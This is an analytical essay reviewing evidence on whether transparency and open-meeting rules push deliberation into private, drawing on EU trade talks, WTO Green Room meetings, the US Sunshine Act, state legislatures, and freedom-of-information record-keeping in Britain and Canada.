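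She asked her interviewees about evasion and found no sign of it, though officials evading a transparency rule might not have admitted it. She also couldn't show that the informal contacts followed the opening, because both had grown gradually. Monitoring groups had existed since 2011, three years before Malmström's announcement.

In separate interviews, Commission officials described something much closer to displacement. Because outsiders could request emails about the talks, officials became careful about what they wrote and discussed matters in person or by phone to avoid creating documents they would later have to release. EU and American trade officials also met without publishing minutes. This evidence is thin, since the claim about emails and calls rests largely on one official and nobody counted the calls before and after the talks became more open.

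Sources disagree about whether the American monitoring group existed before the opening. One account says the Parliament created it in September 2015, after the opening. But Coremans reports special arrangements to keep the group running during the 2014 elections, which would mean it already existed. If she is right, openness can't have led to the group's creation, though it may have made the group busier.

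The two sets of interviews don't necessarily conflict. Coremans studied how the Commission dealt with the Parliament, while the officials who described avoiding email were talking mostly about the negotiations themselves. The same people could have explained more to members of the Parliament while writing less to one another.

Some politicians also took harder positions in public. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, complained about the Commission's concessions, and his complaints left it less room to compromise. Commission officials still thought that publishing their proposals had helped them as negotiators, because the Americans could see that European resistance was genuine. The episode is consistent with Stasavage's argument about posturing, but it also shows why a negotiator might sometimes prefer openness.

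### Did trilogues come from openness or from the need for speed?

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of most EU laws in closed talks called trilogues. These talks spread in the same decades that the Council was opening up, so critics of openness often cite them as an example of how it backfires.

The origins of these informal meetings suggest a cause other than openness. From 1993 the Maastricht Treaty gave the Parliament a joint say with the Council over some laws. When the two disagreed, they had to send large delegations to a formal conciliation committee, and negotiators began meeting in smaller groups to prepare for it. The Amsterdam Treaty, in force from 1999, let them adopt a law at first reading if they agreed by then. This made an early informal deal the quickest way to pass a law, seven years before ministers opened their legislative sessions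 to the public.

Coremans reviews two explanations for this kind of informality. Some researchers emphasise that small meetings save time and give negotiators more flexibility, which matters more as laws become more numerous and technical. Others emphasise that people settle their differences more easily when they trust one another to keep a confidence. Negotiators would value both advantages even if formal meetings had never been public.

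So trilogues arose mainly from the need to reach agreement quickly. Openness may have made them more attractive later, since ministers who have to speak on camera in the Council have another reason to settle matters in a trilogue first. To test this, a researcher could check whether the use of trilogues grew more after 2006 for controversial laws than for routine ones. Even then, the 2004 enlargement could explain part of any increase.

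The Parliament's committees offer the public a partial view of trilogues. The Parliament webcasts committee meetings and asks its rapporteur, the member who steers a law through the Parliament, to report back on the negotiations. Brandsma's *How Transparent are EU Informal Trilogues in Practice?* uses these committee debates to examine what citizens can learn, how rich the information is, and what is missing. Even when the reports are good, citizens hear from one of the negotiators after the event, without seeing the texts, and a rapporteur has little reason to dwell on what she gave away.

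### Private meetings that are older than the opening

The best-known private room in international negotiation is the "Green Room" of the World Trade Organization (WTO). This is the informal name of the director-general's conference room, but people also use it for any meeting of about 20 to 40 delegations chosen from the full membership. The practice comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO replaced in 1995. According to *Who Wants to Work at a Transparent International Organization?* (Kim, 2021), the director-general decided who attended and what they discussed, and governments left out of a confidential meeting might not know about it.

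Openness therefore can't explain how the Green Room began, though it might have made governments use it more. Kim argues that the opposite happened. Developing countries and campaigners attacked the meetings as undemocratic, and directors-general came under pressure to rely on them less.

In *Exclusionary unrepresentative processes behind the MC12 outcome*, Mohamadieh describes the WTO's June 2022 ministerial conference very differently. Small groups negotiated through the last night. At about 4 am they presented the results to an informal meeting of all the delegations, and an hour later the conference was over. No delegation spoke in either the informal meeting or the closing ceremony. Some delegates didn't have the latest text of the most contentious decisions, and they heard about changes to the fishing subsidies agreement only when someone described them aloud.

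Mohamadieh was writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and she doesn't compare the number of small meetings with the number at earlier conferences. Her account does show a formal meeting with almost no substance left. But the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, blamed the war in Ukraine for the small groups, saying that some governments refused to share a room, which campaigners found unconvincing. Another likely reason is that the WTO takes decisions by consensus among more than 160 members, who could hardly draft a text together even in private.

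The UN Security Council's rules have called for public meetings since 1946 unless members decide otherwise, but members now do much of their negotiating in informal consultations, which leave no official record. These consultations became routine only decades later, and no new transparency requirement preceded them. Because the rule stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why members moved when they did, although public meetings may well have made private talks attractive all along.

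Closed rooms at UN climate conferences have a history similar to the Green Room's. As host, France promised that the 2015 conference in Paris would be transparent and participatory. In Climate Action Network's *Transparency* (2015), campaigners complained that from the first day they had been "banned from meetings where decisions are actually made". But leaders had already drafted the Copenhagen Accord in a small private group in 2009, so the Paris complaint is better evidence that the promise changed little than that it made negotiators more secretive.

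The campaigners in Paris wanted to observe governments, while many of those shut out of the WTO's small groups were themselves governments that the result would bind. Mohamadieh says that UN practice, by contrast, is to open small groups to every government taking part. A negotiation can therefore be open to all its parties but closed to the public, and a transparency requirement that gives one group access may not give it to the other.

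### International officials under observation

The staff of an international organisation also take part in these meetings. They draft texts, propose compromises and press delegates to accept them, which can involve favouring one side. In a draft paper, Kim uses a model to explain why officials might stop doing this when every member state can see it, because they need a reputation for impartiality and active mediation would put it at risk.

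In the model, an able official who makes an effort brings about an agreement with probability $p_H$. If she stays passive, the probability is only $q$. She values an agreement at $C$ and, when governments can observe her, gains an extra career benefit $\delta$ if her effort succeeds. She also loses $b$, the damage to her reputation from appearing biased. In an open negotiation she therefore makes an effort only if

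$$p_H(C+\delta)-b>qC$$

In a confidential negotiation $\delta$ and $b$ both disappear, and she always makes the effort because $p_H$ is larger than $q$.

Kim illustrates the model with $C=1$, $p_H=0.15$ and $q=0.05$. Suppose also that $\delta=0.5$. If the official loses 0.1 in reputation by mediating, effort is worth $0.15\times1.5-0.1=0.125$ to her, more than the 0.05 she gets from staying passive. If she loses 0.2, effort is worth only 0.025, so she stays passive and agreement becomes less likely.

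She may also leave. Suppose the reputational loss is 0.15, which makes effort worth 0.075 to her, and she could earn the equivalent of 0.08 elsewhere. She takes the other job. A less able colleague who could earn only 0.04 elsewhere stays and does little, because being passive is still worth 0.05 to him. Under other conditions, openness can instead discourage only the less able from applying.

Kim predicts that officials with long careers ahead of them will hold back the most, but the formula implies the reverse, because a larger $\delta$ makes effort more rewarding. If the official who faced a reputational cost of 0.2 had a career benefit of 1 instead of 0.5, effort would be worth 0.1 and she would go back to mediating. Kim's prediction would follow if a reputation for bias hurt officials more when they had longer careers ahead. That is plausible, but in the model $b$ doesn't depend on career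 length.

Kim tests the argument by comparing two heads of the trade organisation. Eric Wyndham White, who led the GATT from 1948 to 1968, kept delegates up into the small hours and threatened to resign if they didn't agree. The round of talks he mediated in the 1960s cut tariffs on non-agricultural goods by about 35% on average. Supachai Panitchpakdi, who led the WTO from 2002 to 2005, called a confidential Green Room meeting about patents on medicines in December 2002. Excluded governments and campaigners found out and accused him of being undemocratic.

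This episode shows that exposure can damage a mediator, but it doesn't show that Supachai had become passive, since he called the meeting despite the demands for openness. Kim also counted how often books mentioned Wyndham White and Supachai, and found that mentions rose during Wyndham White's term but not during Supachai's. That is a very indirect measure of mediation, and Kim acknowledges that the WTO also had more members and subjects to negotiate.

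The testimony about middle-ranking staff has a similar weakness. Vinod Rege, a retired GATT official, said that staff feared for their careers and so avoided publishing views that the major trading powers disliked. But he was describing pressure from powerful governments, which officials could face as easily in a confidential organisation as in an open one.

In later work, Kim found evidence that openness can make officials bolder. Park and Kim (2023), in *International Bureaucrats under the Spotlight*, studied a 2002 rule that cut the usual wait for the release of internal WTO documents from eight or nine months to between six and twelve weeks. They looked at 182 documents that WTO staff wrote for its council on intellectual property, 85 from before the change and 97 from after.

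Park and Kim needed to know which topics divided governments. The council doesn't vote, so they looked at which governments sponsored documents together. A topic scored high if governments formed separate camps that rarely sponsored documents with each other. Patents scored 0.62, for example, and technical assistance 0.07. Park and Kim then separated new staff documents from additions and revisions to earlier ones, and treated the new ones, 38% of the total, as a sign of initiative.

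After the rule change, staff were significantly more likely to start a new document when the topic was divisive. Before the change, the two were not significantly related. Park and Kim think staff who can't please every government on a divisive topic use published reports to show the public that their organisation is useful. New documents were also more likely than follow-ups to contain words such as "public" and "respond".

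Other events could have produced the same pattern. The HIV/AIDS crisis intensified disputes over patented medicines in the early 2000s, which gave staff more to write about on the most divisive topics. Park and Kim have no comparison group, such as a council whose documents stayed restricted for longer. Also, not every new document is bold, since some only summarise what governments have said.

The results can be reconciled with Kim's model, because writing a balanced report on a dispute carries less risk than telling one side to give way. An official can also appeal to the public while governments bargain in private, as Director-General Okonjo-Iweala did during the talks on COVID-19 vaccine patents. Park and Kim credit her public appeals with helping to produce an agreement in 2022. Mohamadieh, however, says that the text came from a process Okonjo-Iweala had set up with only four countries,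 and that the United States and China settled one of its most contentious parts between themselves. Public appeals and private drafting therefore both seem to have contributed to the agreement.

### What outsiders lose

Defenders of private negotiation usually say that it makes agreement easier. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, accept this but ask who loses from the agreements. They studied trade disputes at the WTO, where a government that complains about another's trade barriers must first consult with it in private. A panel hears the case and publishes a ruling only if these consultations fail. About 63% of disputes never reach a ruling, and roughly half of those end in a settlement.

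Under the WTO's "most-favoured-nation" principle, a country that settles a dispute by lowering a trade barrier for one member must lower it for all. But the defendant wants to concede as little as possible, and the complainant cares mainly about its own exporters, so both may prefer a deal that benefits only the complainant. Before the WTO existed, for instance, Japan responded to American pressure by creating a special category of beef that only the United States exported and easing imports of that category alone.

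Other countries have trouble spotting such deals. Governments' notices of settlements reached before a ruling averaged 9 pages, and some were a single sentence, while notices of settlements reached after a ruling averaged 28 pages. Malaysia and Singapore reached a private deal that came to light only years later. Because the terms are often hidden, Kucik and Pelc looked at what happened to trade instead.

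Their sample covers 242 disputes over goods between 1995 and 2011. For each one, they measured how much of the disputed products the defendant imported from each trading partner in the five years after the dispute ended. They compared complainants with other members, adjusting for how much each had sold before the dispute, the size of the economies and their overall trade. If settlements followed the WTO's principle, complainants should have had no advantage.

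In the model, estimated annual sales after a private settlement were about $750,000 for a complainant and $484,000 for another member. Kucik and Pelc describe this as a 68% advantage, but their dollar figures imply 55%. After a published ruling, the estimated advantage was about 6% and not statistically significant.

Kucik and Pelc conclude that the advantage disappears once the facts of a case are public, which is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports. Their estimate for rulings is too imprecise to rule out an advantage of more than 30%. A rough calculation from their standard errors also suggests that the difference between private settlements and rulings falls just short of conventional statistical significance. In 2022, Parsons and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced five or six of the seven claims they checked, depending on how strictly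 one counts.

Governments also choose which disputes to settle. They may settle early when a barrier mostly affects one exporter, and that exporter would then gain the most even from a fair deal. Kucik and Pelc tested for this selection and found little sign of it when comparing settlements with rulings, but one can't tell from trade figures what the parties agreed. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out concessions on products outside the dispute and settlements that the parties never reported.

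The WTO's consultations were closed from the outset, so the study measures what outsiders lose from private talks, not what they lose when openness pushes a negotiation into private. If that does happen elsewhere, the people left out could get a worse deal as well as less information.

Other governments with an interest in a dispute can sometimes join the consultations as "third parties", which may help prevent discriminatory deals. Earlier research found that their presence more than halves the odds of a settlement, apparently because the two sides try to look tough in front of them. Kucik and Pelc found that it also makes the gains from trade more equal. A Japanese trade official told them that preventing discriminatory deals was one of the main reasons Japan joined other countries' disputes.

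Kucik and Pelc think the main problem is that the terms of settlements stay secret, not that the talks do. They propose oversight of settlements, similar to that in antitrust law, rather than opening the consultations to everyone. Governments could still bargain in private, but they would have to expect someone to check what they had agreed.

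## What did open-meeting laws do to national agencies and legislatures?

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 applies to the deliberations of US federal commissioners wherever they hold them. Diplomats can usually leave a public session and bargain over lunch without breaking any rule, but five commissioners who did the same might violate the Act. To avoid deliberating in public, commissioners have to confer in smaller groups, in writing or through their staff.

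### What the Sunshine Act opened

Congress passed the Act after the Vietnam War and Watergate had made the public more watchful of government. It covers federal agencies headed by a group of members, most of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. In *Government in the Sunshine Act*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) counts about 50 such agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. ACUS is a federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures. The Act doesn't cover departments under a single secretary. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which meets in private, says the Act doesn't cover it either.

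The U.S. Code defines a meeting as deliberations among at least a quorum, the number of members an agency needs to act, that determine official business or lead to its joint conduct. A five-member commission typically has a quorum of three, so two members can discuss anything in private. On a three-member commission the quorum is two, so any substantive conversation between two colleagues can be a meeting.

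The agency must normally announce each meeting a week ahead, whether it will be open or closed. Ten exemptions allow it to close all or part of a meeting. They cover subjects such as classified information, trade secrets, investigations, bank supervision and lawsuits, as well as matters whose early disclosure would probably set off financial speculation or frustrate a planned action. A majority of all members must vote to close the meeting, and the agency must usually publish its reasons and a list of expected participants within a day.

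None of the exemptions protects a discussion just because the members are still making up their minds. The agency must also keep a full transcript or recording of a closed meeting, though for certain subjects it may instead keep minutes that describe every view expressed. It must release whatever parts of this record the exemptions don't cover. A commissioner who wants to try out a half-formed idea therefore has a reason to avoid even closed meetings.

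Anyone can sue to enforce the Act, and a court can order an agency to release a transcript or stop breaking the rules. But a suit brought only to enforce the Act can't overturn a decision made in an improperly closed meeting, so an agency that violates the Act mostly risks embarrassment and legal fees.

### How a commission can decide without an open discussion

In notational voting, an agency circulates a proposal in writing and each member returns a vote. The members never gather, so there is no meeting to open to the public. Members can also talk in groups too small for a quorum, or have their aides negotiate for them, since the Act doesn't apply to staff.

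| Route | Does the Act apply? | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notational vote | No | The result, if the agency publishes it |
| Talks among too few members for a quorum | No | Usually nothing |
| Negotiation between members' staff | No | Usually nothing |
| Closed meeting | Yes | The subject, the reasons for closing it, and any part of the record that isn't exempt |

Small private talks can easily produce a majority. In a five-member commission, a chair who wants three votes needs to persuade only two colleagues, one at a time. For every member to talk privately with every other would take ten conversations. Even then, no member would hear the others answer one another's arguments, and a chair or aide who carried messages between them would know more about everyone's position than anyone else.

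The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes over workplace-safety citations, has only three members, so even two of them can't talk freely in private. A former deputy general counsel who worked at the commission before and after the Act writes for the Cato Institute that commissioners used to visit or call one another to discuss a draft opinion. Afterwards they sent staff lawyers instead, although the president had chosen the commissioners, not their lawyers, for their experience.

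The public had not been watching these discussions, because the commission routinely closed the meetings at which it decided cases, as the Act allows. The commissioners were avoiding the procedure itself, since each new conversation about an opinion needed its own notice and vote. A transparency requirement can therefore displace deliberation even when the public cannot attend, by making short conversations between colleagues too much trouble to hold.

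Agencies can also try to narrow what counts as a meeting. The legal definition excludes informal background discussions, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act (1976)*. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, wanted to use this exclusion for some of its members' conversations. The NRC (1999) reported opponents' objections that commissioners couldn't predict where a conversation would go, and that the minimal records the commission planned to keep would prevent courts from checking.

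### What the agencies' evaluators found

Seven years after the Act took effect, ACUS's first assessment, *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), concluded that members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters. In some agencies, they had moved from group discussion to one-on-one talks, messages through staff, memoranda and written votes. ACUS thought this weakened the members as a group and strengthened their staff and the chair. Congress had expected members to get used to the audience, but ACUS said they had not.

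This direct claim of displacement includes both the setting that members left and the ones they moved to. But the recommendation doesn't specify how many agencies changed or by how much. According to the recommendation, there was also no accepted way to measure the quality of decisions under the Act, so it can't show that decisions became worse.

ACUS returned to the subject in 1995, after commissioners from several agencies sent a letter of complaint. According to Hernandez's *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted*, they wrote that the Act encouraged agencies to adopt inefficient practices to avoid triggering it. A special ACUS committee then held several open meetings with commissioners and journalists, followed by a public hearing. The committee heard many opinions from people who knew the agencies well, but these people had volunteered because they already cared about the Act.

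Randolph May, the lawyer who chaired the committee, later summarised its findings for Congress. According to Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine*, he said that many observers found the open meetings "sterile", with members mostly announcing decisions they had already made. Members feared that a tentative remark would unsettle a market, embarrass a colleague or help somebody sue the agency. If a member played devil's advocate, the press might report the argument as her real view. So members negotiated through their staff or went from office to office, which took far longer than a single group conversation.

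Even the press representatives who opposed any change did not dispute that members were generally reluctant to hold substantive discussions in public, according to an ACUS report quoted in the Cato article. They argued that officials should change their behaviour. Reginald Stuart of the Society of Professional Journalists told the committee that the trouble came from people who didn't want to respect the law. *Dodging the Sunshine* says accomplished professionals have no reason to be afraid to deliberate in public.

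The two sides' agreement that open meetings had little substance makes that claim more credible, but it is weaker evidence that the Act was the cause. Public sessions would have been equally dull if commissioners had never deliberated much as a group, and opponents of the nuclear commission's rule argued that the commission had not shown any harm to collegiality.

*The Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century* (Bull, 2014), a background report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, draws on a survey of 32 agencies by Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers. Fourteen of the agencies reported that they settled more than 75% of matters by notational vote, in which members vote in writing without holding a meeting that the public could attend. Other agencies used notational votes much less.

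These percentages count a routine approval and a major regulation equally. A commission that approved 300 uncontested licences in writing and debated all ten of its important rules in public would report settling 97% of matters by notational vote. The survey also took place more than three decades after the Act, so it can't show whether agencies voted in writing less often before the Act. Busy officials would probably vote in writing on minor business even if all their meetings were closed.

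Agency officials repeated many of the old complaints to the researchers but said they could generally do their work under the existing rules. That led ACUS to make modest recommendations in 2014. It asked agencies to explain which business they conducted outside open meetings and to publish the results of their written votes, without describing what individual members had said. It also thought that banning written votes would make agencies less effective.

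The Congressional Research Service studied how agencies used the exemptions in the Act's first months. According to a newspaper report quoted in a commissioner's speech at the SEC (1977), the SEC used closed meetings more than any other agency and gave valid reasons for only 43 of the 64 it closed. The commissioner said that the depth of the SEC's discussions had often impressed him. Both statements could be true, since the SEC may have held its best discussions in meetings it should have opened.

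Until 2000, agencies also had to report to Congress each year on their meetings. Researchers could use those reports to see whether agencies met less often or closed a larger share of their meetings as they got used to the Act. But commissioners said much of the discussion had moved to phone calls between aides, which the reports did not record.

The 1995 committee had proposed a trial in which participating agencies could meet privately for five to seven years if they published a detailed summary within five working days. In return, they would stop using written votes for important substantive matters and hold regular public meetings. May argued that the public would gain, since citizens often didn't know that aides were negotiating over a matter. Lucy Dalglish, a lawyer testifying for the press, said that proposals to change the Act would "gut" its core. ACUS lost its funding before its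 full membership could consider the plan. In 2014 ACUS did not recommend a trial, but it said that it was still interested in revisiting the proposal and that Congress might wish to authorise a trial if agencies wanted to take part. It thought a trial would provide evidence on whether private meetings promoted collegiality without undermining openness.

### Did open meetings stop legislators from compromising?

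Commissioners have said that openness makes discussion awkward, but legislators have made the stronger claim that it prevents deals. According to Harden and Kirkland's *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (2020), several drafters of the US Constitution thought they could not have reached many of their compromises in public.

Congress opened many of its own committee meetings shortly before it passed the Sunshine Act. In the House of Representatives, the share of hearings and bill-drafting sessions open to the public rose from 56% in 1972 to 92% in 1974, according to *Sunshine Act Overview* (1977). Common Cause, a group that campaigned for open government, studied the effects and concluded that productivity had not fallen, contrary to opponents' fears. But the group had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and two years is a short time for judging the effects on a legislature.

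The US states provide a much better test because they changed their rules at different times. Many state legislatures first came under open-meeting laws and later gained exemptions, which their members justified by saying that openness caused gridlock. Harden and Kirkland compared legislatures before and after both kinds of change. If openness blocks compromise, a legislature should get less done after a law opens its meetings and recover after an exemption closes them.

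In their published study, *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, Harden and Kirkland (2021) looked at five outcomes: how much legislation passed, how far apart the parties were, how partisan voting was, how much policy changed, and whether the budget was late. They generally found negligible effects, and the effects they did find were not consistently in one direction.

Harden and Kirkland describe these near-zero estimates as precise. That precision rules out large effects on gridlock, which a less precise study could have missed, so legislators who blame open meetings for their failure to agree should probably look for another cause.

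The states didn't change their laws at random. A legislature might exempt itself during an unusually bitter period, then become more productive because the bitterness passed. That would make openness look more harmful than it was, so it can't easily explain why the study found no harm. But openness could look less harmful than it was if legislatures closed their meetings just as other events were making compromise harder. In their supporting information, Harden and Kirkland examine whether states were on similar paths before their laws changed and repeat the analysis with other statistical methods. These checks help, but they can't rule out every coincidence.

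The null result is strong evidence that openness does not stop legislators from making deals, but weak evidence about where they make them. Suppose two party leaders used to settle the budget in a committee room and, once the public could attend, moved to an office down the hall. The budget would pass on the same day with the same votes, and all five outcomes would be the same as if the leaders had stayed in the committee room and ignored the audience.

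*It's Transparent*, a master's thesis by Weeks, studied how often state legislators sponsored bills with members of the other party between 2010 and 2016. Competitive general elections made no difference. Primary elections, in which candidates compete for their own party's nomination, may have encouraged or discouraged cooperation depending on how open committee meetings were. This weak evidence suggests that an average effect near zero could hide different responses from members who fear different voters. Sponsoring a bill is public, so the result can't show how members behave in private talks.

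### Who was watching?

Legislators have less reason to avoid meeting in public if the public isn't paying attention. In their later book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden found that open meetings did not change legislators' behaviour or help citizens to change it. Policy matched public opinion equally well in states with open and closed legislatures, according to Notre Dame News' *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry*. Citizens told pollsters they wanted open government, but open meetings didn't make them better informed.

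The book did find a link between open legislatures and a larger number of organised interests. Lobbyists are paid to follow committee meetings that most voters have never heard of, and they can tell when a legislator has dropped a client's amendment. Legislators who want to compromise may therefore have more reason to hide from lobbyists than from anyone else. But lobbyists may also find out what happens in private talks, as they reportedly do in Brussels. Moving the discussion into private would then hide it mainly from citizens, who weren't following the open meetings either.

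### Why the agencies and legislatures look different

Federal commissioners say that an open-meeting law changed how they deliberate, while state legislatures seem not to have changed. Quorum size could explain part of this difference. In a five-member commission, the law applies to any deliberation among three members. In a 40-member senate, a quorum is usually 21, so a dozen senators could settle the terms of a bill without coming close to it. A rule that covers committees would still apply to some smaller groups.

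Legislators can also meet in party caucuses to agree on a position before the formal meeting, and open-meeting rules often don't apply to these caucuses. California's constitution, for example, expressly lets them meet in closed session. A majority party that has settled its position in caucus can win the public vote without persuading anyone else. Commissioners have no comparable institution, so they had to make do with aides and office visits, and they noticed the extra work.

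Open-meeting laws probably changed less for legislators, who already made speeches in public for their voters and negotiated elsewhere. Commissioners had more to lose, at least where they had actually deliberated as a group before the Act. A legislature can also vote to exempt itself from an inconvenient open-meeting law, as many have done, whereas a commission has to persuade Congress or find a way around the law.

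The studies also measured different things. ACUS asked how commissioners reached decisions, while Harden and Kirkland measured what legislatures produced. The commissions might look as unaffected as the legislatures in a comparison of how many rules they issued, and how late, before and after the Act took effect in 1977. Legislators, if interviewed about where they negotiate, might make the same complaints as the commissioners. Both sets of findings are therefore consistent with one explanation, that people who have to negotiate in public find a private way to do it and still reach agreement.

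## Do people write less down when their records can be disclosed?

People who only want to avoid leaving a record can meet as usual and take no minutes, whereas US commissioners who want to avoid an open meeting have to change how they confer. Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws let people request documents that a public body holds, but Access Info Europe (2018) found that most of these laws don't require officials to document their decisions, apparently because everyone assumed the documents would exist.

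In 2018 David Sterling, the head of Northern Ireland's civil service, admitted to an inquiry into a botched green energy scheme that officials had used this gap by not taking minutes of meetings, in order to frustrate FOI requests (BBC News, *RHI Inquiry*). He later clarified that nobody had instructed him not to record meetings between officials and ministers (The Irish News, *David Sterling assures Michelle O'Neill that no Stormont ministers vetoed note taking*, 2018).

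Another senior official, Andrew McCormick, thought the largest single cause was the political parties' fear of leaks. He describes people tweeting from the room where Northern Ireland's ministers held supposedly confidential meetings (*RHI ministerial code almost impossible to enforce says Andrew McCormick*, The Irish News, 2018). Parties that expect leaks have a reason to keep thin records whether or not an FOI law exists. Sterling's admission is good evidence that officials evaded the FOI law, but it describes what they did once the law was in force, so it can't show how much they wrote down before.

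### Fewer records, blander records and less candid advice

Critics of freedom of information laws often say the laws have a "chilling effect". Robert Hazell, a professor at University College London, told an official review, the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, that the phrase covers three separate things: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and a poorer official record (*Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL*, 2015). A poorer record can mean that officials write fewer documents or blander ones.

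Suppose an official thinks a new subsidy will cost three times its budget. She could warn the minister by telephone, leaving no record. She could write only that the scheme "carries some financial risk" and explain the rest in person. Or she could keep her doubts to herself. In the first two cases, the minister learns as much as he would from a frank memo, and only people who read the record later miss the full warning. If she says nothing, the minister may make a worse decision.

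When a file contains no warning, a researcher can't tell whether the official gave one by telephone or stayed silent, and so can't conclude from thin files that ministers got worse advice. Full files don't prove that advice was candid either, because an official can write at length without mentioning the main problem. Researchers mostly have to ask people what they said but didn't record.

### What British officials told researchers

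The UK's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005. Hazell's research group, the Constitution Unit, interviewed 100 people for a study of the Act's impact on central government and 20 for a separate project on policy-making. Ministers strongly believed that the Act had a chilling effect. Officials took a more balanced view and recognised that outsiders were unlikely to request any particular piece of advice. Hazell said he had not found strong evidence that the Act directly caused a chilling effect. Poorer record-keeping had other causes too, such as fewer resources and the arrival of electronic records.

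Some officials may even have kept better records, which would be a discipline effect. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Ben Worthy, who worked on the research with Hazell, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Act had slightly improved central government's records because officials became less sloppy in their emails. He also said that a few local authorities had begun to record less, but that these cases seemed isolated. In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Worthy (2025) adds that officials expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one.

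Worthy finds further support in the statistics on exemptions. Departments can refuse to release documents about policy-making or documents whose release would harm the conduct of public affairs, and their use of these two exemptions has not risen sharply. This is weak support, because if officials had stopped writing down sensitive advice, departments would have less to withhold, and the use of exemptions might stay flat or even fall.

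In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act and was less sure than the UCL researchers. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report* reproduces the committee's conclusions. The committee noted that the Constitution Unit had judged the effect "negligible to marginal", but also that some interviewees had described changes in behaviour at least partly due to the Act. It added that a chilling effect would, by its nature, leave little hard evidence, and it could not say with any certainty whether the Act had caused one. It recommended no major reduction in openness.

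Hazell also warned the later review that stronger secrecy can change record-keeping. In places that exempted all Cabinet papers from disclosure, people sometimes attached other information to those papers to make it exempt too. The documents still existed, but people were using a rule meant to protect ministers' discussions to hide material that had little to do with them.

### Why belief in a chilling effect is weak evidence for one

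Several people who have run the British government are convinced that people write less down when their records can be disclosed. Tony Blair said that the Freedom of Information Act made people more cautious about recording decisions. According to Civil Service World, Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, told the Justice Committee that people "find a medium which is not covered by FoI" and that ministers' mobile phone bills go up. The committee saw no reason why such people would raise the concern if they didn't believe it.

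Politicians who blame the Act for thinner files can be sincere and still be wrong. A minister may correctly remember that files were fuller in the 1990s, but by 2012 officials had also moved from paper to email, and public inquiries had become more likely to publish their minutes. Nobody could observe what the same department would have written down over those years without the Act. Politicians also have a motive to blame a law that has embarrassed them, even if they do so in good faith, and much of their testimony is about what other people do.

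Ministers were also more certain of the effect than officials were. Officials normally draft the advice and the minutes, so they should have been the first to notice if they were writing less. But they might have been reluctant to admit it, because keeping proper records is part of their job.

The belief may also cause some of the behaviour it describes. In its reply to the committee, the government said that the perception of inadequate protection could become self-perpetuating and affect both advice and record-keeping. An official who hears from a former prime minister that written advice is dangerous may write less of it, even if nobody would have requested hers. Hazell said that some of the officials he interviewed were thinking about the Information Commissioner's order, made around that time, to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war.

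The chance of disclosure was small. Between 2005 and 2015, central government received more than 400,000 requests, according to the *Independent Freedom of Information Commission Report*. Departments used the exemption for policy-making about 8,000 times. Requesters appealed 213 of these refusals to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, and he overturned 70 in full and 20 in part. Departments also released some policy documents voluntarily, so the appeals understate how much was released.

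The review replied that the low odds were little comfort to officials, because they can't know in advance which documents somebody will request. That is reasonable, since even a small chance of a very damaging disclosure can deter someone from writing. But the review did not measure whether officials had written less.

A few politicians and officials admitted to deleting messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, and such admissions are more convincing than general complaints. Worthy quotes the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething, who told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting its messages because "They can be captured in an FoI". Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual" just after someone in his chat mentioned FOI.

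These messages show that some senior people destroyed records with the law in mind, but not that the law was the reason the discussion took place on WhatsApp. A 2022 report by the Information Commissioner found that ministers and staff at the health department used private channels extensively, but without intending to avoid FOI. People use WhatsApp because it is quick. It also creates a written record of conversations they might once have had by telephone, so deleting the messages may leave later readers no worse off than before the app existed.

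### Comparing files from before and after a law

A better test of the claims about records comes from Canada, where government archivists compared files from before and after the Access to Information Act of 1983. In *The Access to Information Act and Its Effect on Public Records Creators*, Gilbert (2000) had argued that officials responded to the Act by limiting what they recorded. A government task force then asked the National Archives to check. *In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, describes what the archivists did.

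The archivists expected to find that the Act had harmed record-keeping. They compared records from seven areas of government, using programmes whose purpose had stayed fairly stable, and looked at the number of documents, how comprehensive they were and how fully they described events. Most of the files showed no sign of such harm.

Diplomatic files were among the most sensitive in the sample. The archivists compared the records of Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's visit to Moscow in 1971 with those of Brian Mulroney's in 1993. They found the same kinds of notes on conversations between leaders, in the same detail, and slightly more files for the later visit. Officials kept these notes even though Ottawa and Moscow had a secure telephone link by 1993. Files on public works also still included embarrassing material. One memo recorded a decision to push ahead with the first phase of a project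 in Banff National Park because an environmental assessment might obstruct the second.

The minutes of two committees did become shorter. In one, senior federal and provincial officials discussed Atlantic fisheries, and its minutes from the 1980s and 1990s were considerably shorter than those from the previous two decades. The other advised the environment minister, and its minutes were mostly shorter after 1985. The archivists found no direct evidence that the Act was a significant cause, and attributed the change to administrative needs and the minute-takers' styles.

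That explanation is plausible for the environmental committee, which had decided soon after its creation in 1972 to keep minutes short and usually leave out names. But an access law could also change how a minute-taker writes, and few people would write down that they were shortening the minutes to avoid requests. The other files the archivists examined were also less likely to change. For example, officials had a legal duty to keep the registration files of 24 aircraft, and those files contain little deliberation. Of the records in the study, committee minutes come closest to showing how people argued over a decision, and both sets of minutes got shorter.

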